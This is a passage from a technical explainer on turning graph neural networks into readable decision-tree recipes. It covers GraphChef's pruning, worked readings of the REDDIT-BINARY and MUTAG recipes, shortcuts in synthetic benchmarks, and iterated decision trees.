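This calculation treats each case as if it passed through the trees alone, but nodes also depend on their neighbours. A node with four neighbours gets a correct row only if it and all four neighbours are in the right state. If each node is right with probability 0.98, the row is correct about 90% of the time after one layer, but only 36% of the time for a node with 50 neighbours.

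A wrong row doesn't always lead to a wrong state. If the test is "more than 45 neighbours" in some state, a count of 59 instead of 60 makes no difference. Errors matter when a count is near a threshold or when two counts are nearly equal, and in those cases a single error can spread widely. Suppose the network puts a user with 46 neighbours in the active state, but the tree puts that user in the central state. All 46 neighbours are then counted as having one central neighbour too many. For those that should have none, the result of the next tree's test, "at least one central neighbour", changes from no to yes.

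Replacing the perceptrons with unpruned trees lowers test accuracy by at most two percentage points on most of the benchmarks, and by four on Mutagenicity. This suggests that errors don't usually build up enough to change many predictions, although accuracy could also stay level if the trees lost some correct answers and gained others.

One could instead fit the trees in order, training each on the states that the earlier trees produce, so that later trees could learn to correct some of the earlier errors. The iterated decision trees of Pluska and colleagues partly do this, because each tree's tests refer to the leaves of the previous tree. In GraphChef, the trees do not affect one another's fit until pruning.

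### Pruning all the trees together

GraphChef's pruning adapts a method from the 1980s called reduced error pruning. The method replaces a decision node and everything below it with a leaf, labelled with the most common class among the examples that reach that node. It keeps the change if the smaller tree makes no more errors than the larger one on examples set aside for this test.

GraphChef has several trees, most of which predict states rather than classes. Müller and colleagues therefore judge each change to a tree by the accuracy of the entire recipe. They replace a decision node in one tree, run the graphs through all the trees and count how many final predictions match the true labels. This accounts for errors that pass from tree to tree, because a change in an early tree matters only if it affects the final predictions.

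Pruning requires choosing which graphs to test the branches on. The training graphs are a poor choice because the trees were fitted to them. A branch that exists only to classify three odd nodes correctly will look useful on those graphs. The validation graphs were not used for fitting, but there are few of them. If none of them reaches a branch, removing it can't change the validation accuracy, so the method removes it even if it handles a real but rare case.

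Müller and colleagues use both sets. They accept a replacement if validation accuracy doesn't fall and if training accuracy doesn't fall below validation accuracy. If $A$ is accuracy before the change and $A'$ accuracy after it, the conditions are

$$A'_{\text{val}} \ge A_{\text{val}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A'_{\text{train}} \ge A'_{\text{val}}.$$

Suppose that a recipe currently has a training accuracy of 80% and a validation accuracy of 74%. Four possible changes, again invented, would have these results:

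| Training accuracy after | Validation accuracy after | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 74% | Accept |
| 80% | 73% | Reject, because validation accuracy falls |
| 73% | 74% | Reject, because training accuracy falls below validation accuracy |
| 77% | 76% | Accept |

The gap between training and validation accuracy limits how much training accuracy a recipe can lose in pruning. The recipe in the example can lose six points, as long as its validation accuracy stays at 74%. A recipe that has overfitted more has a larger gap, so it can lose more branches.

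The order matters because each removal affects whether later ones are acceptable. GraphChef starts with the decision node that handles the fewest data points, which is the most likely to reflect coincidence. A node always handles more data than any node below it in its tree, so GraphChef also works upwards from the leaves and tries to trim a branch before cutting it off entirely. It goes through all the nodes repeatedly until it can't remove any more. Riddle's lecture notes (1998) describe the more usual order, which is to remove at each step the node whose removal most improves validation accuracy. That order makes more use of the validation set, and if the set is small, the largest gain may well be luck.

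Pruning is slow compared with growing the trees. The number of runs over the dataset grows with the square of the number of leaves, so a recipe with 250 leaves could require about 62,500 runs. Müller and colleagues report that pruning takes one to two minutes for PROTEINS and about ten minutes for REDDIT-BINARY, where training the network can take an hour. On OGBN-Arxiv, which has a larger graph and larger trees, pruning took too long to be feasible.

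"Lossless" pruning ends when no acceptable change is left. Lossy pruning then repeatedly removes the node whose removal lowers validation accuracy least. It saves a version each time it has removed another 10% of the nodes left after lossless pruning, so if 90 were left, it saves one after every 9 removals. These versions and the losslessly pruned recipe make ten levels, and users of the online tool can move between them with a slider.

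### How much pruning removes

The following table gives the average number of tests in a recipe, added up over all its trees. "Both" stands for GraphChef's own method.

| Dataset | Unpruned | Training set only | Validation set only | Both, lossless | Both, lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 205 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 17 |
| Negative Evidence | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| BA-Shapes | 30 | 21 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
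| Tree-Cycles | 19 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 30 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| BA-2Motifs | 141 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 19 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Mutagenicity | 375 | 154 | 56 | 91 | 50 |
| BBBP | 366 | 88 | 8 | 46 | 31 |
| PROTEINS | 206 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 218 | 20 | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 248 | 53 | 28 | 49 | 38 |
| COLLAB | 301 | 36 | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Lossless pruning removes about 62% of the tests on the six synthetic datasets and 84% on the seven real-world ones, averaged over datasets. Lossy pruning raises these averages to 68% and 87%. The synthetic average is lower mainly because four of the six recipes were already small before pruning.

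The remaining sizes vary a lot. A recipe with 9 tests, as on PROTEINS, is easy to take in, but the Mutagenicity recipe has 91, which is too many to take in easily, and lossy pruning still leaves 50. Sizes also differ between runs on the same dataset, with a standard deviation of 6 on PROTEINS, 16 on MUTAG and 36 on Mutagenicity.

The recipes Müller and colleagues print can be smaller than these averages suggest. The REDDIT-BINARY recipe they describe has only seven different tests, although the trees may repeat some of them. The average for that dataset is 49 after lossless pruning and 38 after lossy pruning, so a user who trains a new model on it will probably get a longer recipe than the published one.

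### Which set to prune on

Müller and colleagues conclude that using both sets works best. Averages over the seven real-world datasets, calculated from their results, show what each choice costs:

| Pruning | Tests | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 77.4% |
| Training set only | 55 | 77.9% |
| Validation set only | 21 | 74.7% |
| Both, lossless | 39 | 76.9% |
| Both, lossy | 28 | 76.4% |

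Pruning on the validation set alone removes too much. Accuracy falls on all seven datasets, by up to five points on MUTAG. On BBBP this method leaves an average of 8 tests with a standard deviation of 10, so in some runs it must have removed almost all the tests.

The case against pruning on the training set alone is weaker. On these seven datasets it is never less accurate than GraphChef's combined method, and on six it is one or two points more accurate. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no reason to prefer the combined method for accuracy. The combined method's advantage is smaller recipes overall, and nearly all of that reduction comes from Mutagenicity and BBBP, where it leaves 137 tests in total instead of 242. On the other five datasets it leaves 135 instead of 140, and on IMDB-BINARY pruning on the training set alone gives the smaller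 recipe. So the combined method mainly helps when the trees would otherwise stay large.

Müller and colleagues also observe that pruning can raise test accuracy, probably because it removes overfitted branches. With their lossless method, accuracy rises on only one of the 13 datasets (BBBP, from 82% to 83%), stays the same on nine and falls on three.

### What "lossless" means

The largest of those three falls is on MUTAG, where test accuracy drops from 88% to 85%. This is possible because "lossless" refers to accuracy on the validation set. The method tests hundreds of changes on the same few validation graphs and keeps every change that doesn't lower accuracy on them, so it removes some branches that would have been useful on other graphs.

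However, the MUTAG result is weak evidence of a real loss. The dataset has 188 compounds, so a drop of three percentage points is about six compounds across all ten test sets, and the standard deviation between splits is 6 to 8 points. The scores on Mutagenicity and REDDIT-BINARY each fall by one point. Lossless pruning therefore seems to do little harm, but despite its name, it cannot guarantee that nothing is lost.

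Another problem is that the accuracies for lossy pruning may be slightly too high. Müller and colleagues chose by hand how far to prune the trees for each dataset, using their online tool, which displays test accuracy next to the slider. Anyone who picks a level while looking at the test accuracy is likely to pick one where it happens to be good.

Lossless pruning also doesn't preserve agreement with the dish network. The trees are trained to reproduce the network's states, but pruning uses accuracy on the true labels. If removing a branch corrects one prediction and makes another wrong, validation accuracy stays the same and the branch can be pruned, even if the recipe previously agreed with the network on both graphs.

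One could preserve fidelity by pruning with the network's predictions instead of the true labels. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) judges its trees against network predictions too, although it does not involve graphs. Its trees replace networks that control a team of agents, and it measures how often tree and network choose the same action in 20,000 situations not used in training. These trees are much larger than GraphChef's, with about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

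Judging pruning by the true labels makes sense if the recipe is meant to replace the network, but not if it is meant to express the dish network's reasoning, as Müller and colleagues also describe it. Pruning can make a layer's tree put many nodes in states that the network would not have given them, as long as the final predictions are no less accurate. The unpruned trees are a better starting point for understanding what the dish network computes, though on Mutagenicity they contain 375 tests, compared with 91 in the pruned recipe.

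## Reading a recipe, and the shortcuts that recipes reveal

Müller and colleagues work out what the states in a recipe mean layer by layer. They name each state of the first layer in plain words, use these names to interpret the second layer's tree, and continue until they reach the decoder. The state numbers are arbitrary, and the same number can mean different things in different layers.

### REDDIT-BINARY from front to back

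In REDDIT-BINARY, each graph is a thread of users connected by replies, and the recipe has to tell question-and-answer threads from discussions. The users have no features, so they all start in state 2 and the first layer sorts them by their number of neighbours:

| State after the first layer | Test | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 3 neighbours | Inactive user |
| 4 | 4 to 45 neighbours | Active user |
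| 0 | More than 45 neighbours | Central user |

The second layer's tree combines a user's own name with the names of the neighbours. Müller and colleagues list its states one by one, but the tree is easier to follow in the order in which it probably applies its tests:

1. A user with no central neighbour goes to state 1.
2. An inactive user goes to state 4 with exactly one central neighbour and to state 0 with two or more.
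3. An active or central user who has a central neighbour goes to state 0 with at most two active neighbours and to state 2 with three or more.

The decoder classifies a thread as question-and-answer if at least 15 users are in state 0 after the second layer. A user is in state 0 if they are inactive and connected to at least two central users, or if they are active or central and connected to at least one central user but at most two active users.

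In an invented thread, users A and B receive all the replies. Of the other users, 20 reply to both, 50 only to A and 40 only to B.

| Users | Neighbours of each | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 and 60 | Central | State 1 |
| 20 who replied to both | 2 | Inactive | State 0 |
| 90 who replied to one | 1 | Inactive | State 4 |

There are 20 users in state 0, so this is a question-and-answer thread. If six of those 20 had replied only to A, the count would be 14 and the thread would be a discussion.

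The recipe classifies a perfect star as a discussion, although Müller and colleagues see it as confirming their belief that question-and-answer threads are more "star-like", with many people around a few central users. If a hundred people reply to one central user and to nobody else, all hundred are in state 4 and the central user is in state 1, which the recipe counts as a discussion. To identify a question-and-answer thread, it checks for people who connect two stars, or for fairly active people around a central user.

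Their summary also describes the active and central users in state 0 as writing mostly with inactive users. This is true of a central user, who has at least 46 neighbours, as long as there are few other central users. It can be false of an active user, for example one whose four neighbours are one central user, two active users and one inactive user.

### A misprint and how to catch it

The published table contains a mistake in the rule that puts the 20 users of the invented thread in state 0. It lists the rule as "State 0 nodes with more than one state 0 neighbor" and describes it as a rule about inactive users, but inactive users are in state 2, and state 0 nodes are the central users.

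The other rows of the table show that the interpretation is correct and the rule beside it has the wrong state number. A decision tree gives every node exactly one state. Under the printed rule, however, an inactive user with two central neighbours would match none of the four states, and a central user with two central and three active neighbours would match both state 0 and state 2. Changing "state 0 nodes" to "state 2 nodes" in the rule fixes both problems.

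Another slip is in the table for BA-Shapes, where a rule in the fourth layer counts neighbours in state 3, although the third layer's tree produces only states 0, 1 and 4. The rule would make sense if it counted neighbours in state 0. Two other rules, one for BA-Shapes and one for MUTAG, are missing a number.

These mistakes don't affect the trees, which a computer runs without any names. But most people will want a recipe for the statement about the dataset, which a person writes by hand. If the method's designers mislabel states in recipes with a few dozen tests, other readers will too. Checking for gaps and overlaps catches some of the errors, and following a few invented graphs through the trees catches others.

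Even a correct reading of a recipe describes only one trained model. *DT+GNN*, by Müller and colleagues, presents a recipe for REDDIT-BINARY that also begins by finding users with many neighbours. It then counts those users' neighbours who interacted with at least two others, and requires 25 of them for the question-and-answer class. Both recipes use the people around the central users, so the idea that these people matter is better supported than either threshold, 15 or 25.

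### MUTAG and the nitro groups

The task in MUTAG is to predict which compounds cause mutations in bacteria. Müller and colleagues point out in *DT+GNN* that every compound in MUTAG has a nitro group (NO2), so its presence can't separate the classes. Several papers on explaining GNNs nonetheless treat the nitro group as the correct explanation, because chemists associate it with mutations. Müller and colleagues trace the problem to several papers that use a different dataset, Mutagenicity, and call it MUTAG.

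Müller and colleagues summarise their 2024 recipe as requiring at least twelve atoms other than oxygen and at least eight atoms that meet further conditions. The encoder puts all atoms in the same state, so the recipe doesn't use the atom types at all. It recovers some of this information from the number of neighbours, which works because the graphs leave out hydrogen:

| Layer | State | Test | Typical atoms |
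|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Fewer than two neighbours | Oxygen |
| First | 3 | At least two neighbours | Carbon and nitrogen |
| Second | 0 | More neighbours in state 1 than in state 3 | Nitrogen in a nitro group |
| Second | 5 | All others | Atoms not bound mainly to oxygen |
| Third | 0 | No neighbour in state 5 | Oxygen in a nitro group |
| Third | 3 | At least one neighbour in state 5 | Nearly all other atoms |
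| Fourth | 5 | Not in state 3, or at least three neighbours in state 3, or one neighbour in state 3 and two in state 0 | Nitro groups and branching points |
| Fourth | 1 | All others | Carbon in the middle of a ring's edge |

The decoder requires at least twelve atoms in state 3 after the third layer and at least eight in state 5 after the fourth. The twelve are atoms other than the oxygens of nitro groups. They can include the oxygen of a hydroxyl group on a carbon ring, which is in state 3 because the carbon next to it is in state 5, so "twelve atoms other than oxygen" is not quite right.

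Each nitro group contributes its own three atoms to the count of eight. The ring carbon that holds it usually counts as well, because it has three neighbours in state 3. So does every carbon where two rings meet. Here are the results for four simple compounds, which are worked out from the printed rules and are not laboratory findings:

| Compound | Atoms towards the twelve | Atoms towards the eight | Class under the recipe |
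|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene (one ring) | 7 | 4 | Not mutagenic |
| Nitronaphthalene (two rings) | 11 | 6 | Not mutagenic |
| Nitroanthracene (three rings) | 15 | 8 | Mutagenic |
| Dinitronaphthalene (two rings, two nitro groups) | 12 | 10 | Mutagenic |

The recipe partly agrees with the chemists' account, since a second nitro group can change a compound's class. But one nitro group is enough when the compound has three rings and not when it has two, so the rule depends as much on size and branching as on nitro groups. Debnath and colleagues, who published the compounds in 1991, correlated mutagenicity with hydrophobicity and molecular orbital energies, neither of which is included in the graphs. Larger ring systems tend to be more hydrophobic, so the recipe may be using size as a substitute for hydrophobicity, but the trees cannot confirm this.

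The MUTAG recipe in *DT+GNN* is much simpler. It counts atoms with three neighbours that each have at least two neighbours, and classifies a compound as mutagenic if it has four or more such atoms. Müller and colleagues report 89% accuracy for it. The four compounds above have 1, 3, 5 and 4 such atoms, so both recipes classify them the same way. A chemist looking for a hypothesis in these data would do better to start from the shorter recipe, but should not read much into the particular numbers in either recipe.

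### How recipes solve the synthetic benchmarks

Researchers built the synthetic benchmarks to have a known explanation. A program generates a base graph and attaches small patterns, called motifs, to it, and the classes depend on these motifs. The recipes show that a model often doesn't need to recognise an entire motif to classify well.

In Tree-Cycles, the base graph is a balanced binary tree and the motifs are rings of six nodes. The task is to predict whether each node belongs to a ring. In a balanced binary tree, a leaf has one neighbour, the root has two, and every other node has three. In a ring, every node has two neighbours except the one that connects it to the tree. Nodes with two neighbours are therefore very rare in the tree and very common in the rings. The recipe identifies these nodes in the first layer. In the second, it marks the nodes that have more neighbours of this kind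 than leaf neighbours, which already includes every ring node. After two layers, a node's state depends only on nodes up to two steps away, and the opposite node of the ring is three steps away, so the recipe cannot have used the ring's closure to identify its nodes.

A graph with a long chain hanging from the tree would expose the difference. The nodes inside the chain also have two neighbours, so the recipe would put most of them in the cycle class although there is no cycle. The printed rules aren't perfect even on the original data. If no ring is attached to the root, the root has two neighbours, and the root and its two children end up in the cycle class. These three errors among 871 nodes are too few to stop the average accuracy from rounding to 100%.

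Tree-Grid uses the same kind of tree with 3-by-3 grids attached. Corner nodes have two neighbours, so the recipe again starts from those. It then marks the nodes next to a corner, uses these to find the corners and centre, and finally finds the remaining grid nodes. The recipe classifies a corner node without any information about the opposite corner, four steps away.

BA-2Motifs has 1,000 graphs, half with a cycle of five nodes and half with a "house", which is a square with a triangular roof. The recipe counts the nodes that look like part of a house and puts the graph in the house class if there are at least five, and in the cycle class otherwise. Müller and colleagues note that the recipe contains nothing about cycles.

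The test for a house works because the two nodes where the roof meets the walls are well connected, with at least three neighbours each, and every node of the house is next to at least one of them. The third layer marks a node as a candidate if it has more well-connected neighbours than neighbours of degree one (nodes with a single neighbour), so all five house nodes become candidates. The fourth layer keeps nodes with at least two candidate neighbours, and all five pass again. In a ring, usually only the node that joins it to the base graph has three neighbours. The two nodes on the far side of the ring aren't next to it and don't become candidates, so only the joining node passes the fourth layer's test. The recipe would make a mistake only if the base graph contained four more nodes that passed this test.

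This is a sound way to choose between two options, but "cycle" means only "fewer than five house-like nodes". A graph with neither motif would usually be classified as a cycle, and a graph with both would be classified as a house.

BA-Shapes also has houses, and each node's class is either its position in a house (top, middle or bottom) or the base graph. Nodes in the base graph generally have many neighbours, so the recipe treats nodes with at most three well-connected neighbours as house candidates. This degree shortcut separates the houses from the base graph, but the recipe still needs the shape of the house to tell the positions apart. A middle node has three candidate neighbours, the top node is next to both middle nodes, and a bottom node is next to one.

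These rules are right on the data because the shortcut and the motif always give the same answer there. Checking the rest of a ring would not make a network trained on the labels any more accurate. Faber and colleagues, and Himmelhuber and colleagues, had already described such flaws in the benchmarks by 2021. A recipe adds direct evidence that a trained model relies on these shortcuts. An explainer can therefore be correct when it highlights only part of a motif, which matters for benchmarks that score explanations against the entire motif.

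Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on what the recipe is for. The rule "next to a node with two neighbours" describes Tree-Cycles accurately, and it is more informative than "in a cycle" because it shows how weak the benchmark is. However, it would fail as a cycle detector in other graphs.

### What makes a recipe hard to read

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the complexity of a single decision tree by its depth, number of nodes and number of leaves. The number of leaves equals the number of rules, and the depth is the most tests one example can require. The REDDIT-BINARY recipe is tiny by these measures, since its trees have ten leaves in total and none is more than three tests deep.

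The recipe is short, but classifying a thread by hand means applying the trees to every user. With an average of 430 users per thread and up to five tests for each, that could take more than 2,000 tests. A reader can therefore understand the rule and still need a computer to predict its result for a given thread.

Nested definitions make a recipe harder to read than a large number of leaves does. The REDDIT-BINARY recipe fits in one sentence because it has only two layers. In the MUTAG recipe, the fourth layer's states are defined using the third layer's, and so on down to the first, so a sentence that spelled out every definition would be unreadable. Naming the states solves this problem by hiding detail. For example, "oxygen" means "fewer than two neighbours", which also covers a chlorine atom or the carbon of a methyl group. A reader who forgets this will also misread the later layers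 that depend on it.

A state with several alternative conditions is hard to name. For example, state 0 in the second layer of the REDDIT-BINARY recipe includes both inactive users around several central users and active users around one central user. The reader must either invent a vague name such as "question-and-answer user" or remember the full list of conditions. Such states can arise because training does not reward the model for separating kinds of node that the decoder treats alike.

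Readers have to work through some unnecessary parts of a recipe. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that the paths of a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions. An entire layer of a recipe can also be redundant, as in the one for BA-2Motifs, where the second layer only renumbers the first layer's states. State 5 means "one neighbour" after the first layer and "three or more neighbours" after the second. The third layer in the published table has a rule about neighbours in state 5, which Müller and colleagues interpret as neighbours of degree one, the meaning state 5 had after the first layer.

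Recipes for datasets with many features are harder to read. On citation networks, Müller and colleagues found that even pruned trees often had paths of 20 or more tests. They consider trees with close to 100 tests impractical to interpret.

Their interactive web tool makes recipes easier to follow. It shows the tree for one layer on the right and part of an example graph on the left, with the nodes coloured by state. Users can step through the layers and switch to another graph or dataset. Clicking a node highlights its path through the tree, which is especially useful when several leaves lead to the same state. Most graphs are too large to display in full, so the tool shows only an excerpt. This makes it better for checking what a state means than for checking a count over a whole graph.

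### Evidence from human readers

Müller and colleagues argue that people can understand their recipes, but they report no study with readers. Studies of simpler rules give some idea of what to expect.

The most relevant study is *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). Participants saw six attributes of a mushroom or a wine and predicted which of two classes an AI system would choose. Some of the 340 participants were given a decision tree with a depth of two or three. The tree agreed with the AI system on 90% of the cases, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. People scored 79% on mushrooms and 75% on wines with the tree in view, and 64% on both when they had to remember it. Guessing would have given 50%. These scores may be higher than most people would achieve, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension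 check.

Memory probably matters for recipes too, since every tree after the first depends on definitions from earlier ones. In interviews for the same study, some people remembered the wrong threshold or couldn't recall which attribute came next. Depth made no significant difference, but the study compared two levels with three, which is little evidence about a stack of five or more trees.

People who can follow a rule can't always state it. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants who had received fully correct explanations correctly predicted at least 80% of an AI system's decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule correctly. Nine gave a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. A recipe gives readers the exact tests, so they don't have to infer them, but they still have to turn the tests into a general statement.

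Short written rules do better. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested simplified rules about loans and fraud, and 92–100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different forms of rule, so there may be no single best way to present a recipe.

In *GnnXemplar*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to compare written rules with pictures of subgraphs as explanations of a GNN's classes, and they preferred the written rules. That supports writing recipes out in words, although a preference doesn't show that people understood the rules. Raw rules may also need a simpler presentation. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants found a medical model's output easier to interpret when the researchers had simplified its presentation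 than as raw rules.

People also use explanations to work out what would change a result, and trees seem less helpful for this. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change one attribute to make the AI system switch its answer. On the wine data, participants with a tree succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 44% for those with a list of numerical weights. The same task would probably be harder with a graph recipe. Deleting one reply from a Reddit thread lowers the neighbour counts of two users, and if either stops being central, the states of all that user's neighbours may change.

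## Distilling an ordinary trained network into iterated decision trees

GraphChef can only turn a dish network into trees. Someone with an ordinary trained GNN would have to train a dish network on the same data, and the recipe would explain the new network instead of the old one. Pluska and colleagues distil the ordinary network itself into iterated decision trees (IDTs). They apply the method to GINs and to Graph Convolutional Networks (GCNs), a design by Kipf and Welling that scales down each neighbour's vector according to how many neighbours the two nodes have.

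Each leaf of a tree that imitates an ordinary layer has to predict a vector of real numbers. Later trees only use whether a graph node reached a certain leaf or group of leaves, not the vectors themselves.

### Counting nodes in a neighbourhood

Every test in an IDT asks how many nodes in some neighbourhood have some property. Pluska and colleagues write this as

$$S\varphi > n,$$

which means that more than $n$ of the nodes in the neighbourhood $S$ have the property $\varphi$. They call $S$ a modal parameter, a term from modal logic. The table lists the possible neighbourhoods of a node $v$. The last column applies them to node a of the four-node graph from the first section, in which a and d have attribute q and the edges are a–b, a–c, b–c and b–d.

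| Symbol | Nodes it covers | Nodes with q, seen from a |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | $v$ itself | 1 |
| $A$ | The neighbours of $v$ | 0 |
| $I+A$ | $v$ and its neighbours | 1 |
| $1$ | All nodes in the graph | 2 |
| $1-I$ | All nodes except $v$ | 1 |
| $1-A$ | All nodes except the neighbours of $v$ | 2 |
| $1-I-A$ | All nodes except $v$ and its neighbours | 1 |

There is also a symbol 0 for the empty neighbourhood. Testing a node's own property is a special case, because $I\varphi > 0$ is true exactly when the node has $\varphi$. Combinations of "more than" tests can express "exactly $n$" and "fewer than $n$".

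The symbols are also matrices, which makes the counts easy to compute. $I$ is the identity matrix, $1$ is a matrix filled with ones, and $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge connects two nodes. If a column of zeros and ones records which nodes have q, multiplying it by $A$ counts each node's neighbours with q. For node b, the row of $A$ is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the column is (1, 0, 0, 1), so the count is

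$$1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2.$$

Properties can be nested. The first section applied the rule "more than one neighbour that does not have exactly one q-neighbour" by hand. In this notation it is

$$A\big(\neg(Aq = 1)\big) > 1,$$

where $\neg$ means "not", and a computer evaluates it from the inside out:

| Expression | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
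| $Aq$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $Aq = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\neg(Aq = 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A(\neg(Aq = 1))$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $A(\neg(Aq = 1)) > 1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is (0, 1, 1, 0), so the rule is true for b and c. (Pluska and colleagues call the attribute $U_1$ and number the nodes from 0 to 3.)

### The algorithm

The method starts with a trained network and the graphs used to train it. The node attributes have to be yes-or-no facts, such as "is a carbon atom". These attributes are the first properties that the trees can test. The algorithm then works through the network one layer at a time:

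1. Make a table with one row for every node in every graph. For each known property and each neighbourhood, add a column with the number of nodes in that neighbourhood that have the property.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts each node's vector after the network's first layer from these columns.
3. Turn groups of the tree's leaves into new properties and work out which nodes have them. Add them to the known properties.
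4. Repeat these steps for each further layer of the network, each time with the larger set of properties.
5. Fit a last tree that predicts the class the network gives to the whole graph.

A network with three layers therefore produces four layers of trees. The last layer only counts over all nodes in the graph, so every node has the same values in the table and gets the same answer.

The four-node graph can illustrate one round. Suppose that the network's vectors have a single entry, and that its values are 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the targets used for the same nodes in the first section. With the neighbourhoods $I$, $A$ and $I+A$, the table is:

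| Node | $Ip$ | $Iq$ | $Ap$ | $Aq$ | $(I+A)p$ | $(I+A)q$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The tests $Iq > 0$ and $Aq > 0$ are equally good for the first split. If the tree uses $Aq > 0$ and then separates b from c with $Aq > 1$, it has three leaves, for nodes with no q-neighbour, exactly one, and at least two. This is the tree that Pluska and colleagues use in their own example of a layer. They group its leaves by hand into four properties:

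| Node | No q-neighbour | At least two | Not exactly one | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next tree can now apply the nested rule with one test, "more than one neighbour with the property 'not exactly one'".

A node here can have several properties at once, as b does, whereas a node in GraphChef's dish network has exactly one state after each layer. The old properties also stay in the table, so any later tree can use them. In GraphChef, only the decoder can use states from before the previous layer.

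With longer vectors, the fitting algorithm still chooses tests that make the targets in each group similar. Scikit-learn, the library that Pluska and colleagues cite for this step, averages the reduction in variance over all entries. Entries that vary more therefore have more influence on the choice of tests, even if later layers of the network hardly use them.

Each tree only roughly approximates its layer. The trees for the intermediate layers have at most four leaves, so each can predict at most four different vectors for all the nodes in a dataset. The method uses these trees only to find out which nodes the network treats alike, so they don't need to reproduce the vectors accurately.

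The columns in each table come from earlier trees, not from the network, so each tree gets the same kind of input during fitting as in the finished IDT, unlike a GraphChef tree. An IDT can still lose information at every layer. If no early tree separates two kinds of node whose difference matters for the class, later trees must distinguish them in some other way.

### Grouping the leaves

A tree with $k$ leaves has $2^k$ possible groups of leaves, counting the empty one. Adding a property for each group would make the tables very large, and Pluska and colleagues observed that later trees don't use most of these properties. They therefore use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each leaf as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest predictions until one group contains all the leaves. Each of the $k$ single leaves and each group formed by the $k-1$ merges becomes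 a property, for a total of $2k-1$.

| Leaves | All possible groups | Groups from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 15 |

A full tree of depth two has four leaves and so adds seven properties. One of them is the group of all leaves, written $\top$, which is true for every node. The next tree can use it to test degrees and graph sizes, because $A\top$ counts all of a node's neighbours and $1\top$ counts all nodes in the graph.

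The clustering can miss a useful group. In the four-node example, the three leaves predict 0.15 for a and d, 0.9 for c, and 0.8 for b. The predictions for b and c are closest, so the first merge joins their leaves and gives the property "at least one q-neighbour". The second merge combines all three leaves, so the clustering never produces the group "not exactly one q-neighbour", which the nested rule needs.

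The next tree could still express the rule by testing the two parts of the missing group separately, checking whether a node has two neighbours of the first kind, two of the second, or one of each. This takes four tests on three levels instead of a single test. Pluska and colleagues limit intermediate trees to two levels, so this tree would be too deep.

The example is a little unfair to the heuristic, because these target values have nothing to do with the rule. A network that had learned the rule might give similar vectors to nodes with no q-neighbours and nodes with two, and the clustering would then merge those leaves. The heuristic therefore works best when the network already represents the useful distinctions clearly.

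### Tests on proportions

Counts are a natural match for GIN, which adds up the neighbours' vectors. They suit GCN less well, because its layer is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\bigg(W^{(k)}\Big(\frac{h_v^{(k-1)}}{d_v} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\Big)\bigg)$$

where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$, $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A neighbour with q adds less to the result if the node has many other neighbours. A tree that can only count would need a separate threshold for each number of neighbours to imitate this.

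Pluska and colleagues therefore add tests of the form $S\varphi > p$, where $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Such a test is true if the share of nodes in the neighbourhood with property $\varphi$ is greater than $p$. Tests on counts use whole-number thresholds, so the two kinds can't be confused. Computing a share requires only one extra division.

In the four-node graph, the fraction of neighbours that have q is 0 for a, 2/3 for b, 1/2 for c and 0 for d. The test "more than half the neighbours have q", or $Aq > 0.5$, is true only for b. The count test $Aq > 0$ is true for b and c.

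A share only approximates what a GCN computes for a node, because the network also gives less weight to neighbours that have many neighbours themselves. Of c's two neighbours, only a has q, so the share is one half and a contributes $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 2} = 0.5$. If b had q instead, the share would still be one half, but the contribution would be $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3} \approx 0.41$, since b has three neighbours. Shares match the GCN more closely at the end of the network, where it averages the vectors of all nodes with equal weight. A test such as "more than 31% of all nodes have this property" corresponds well to that step.

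GraphChef can't test what share of a node's neighbours are red, and IDTs have no feature that compares the number of red neighbours with the number of blue ones. The tests "more than half are red" and "more red than blue" are equivalent if every neighbour is red or blue, but they can differ if some are white.

### Choices that affect readability

The general method allows trees of any depth and all the neighbourhoods in the table. Pluska and colleagues restrict it in several ways.

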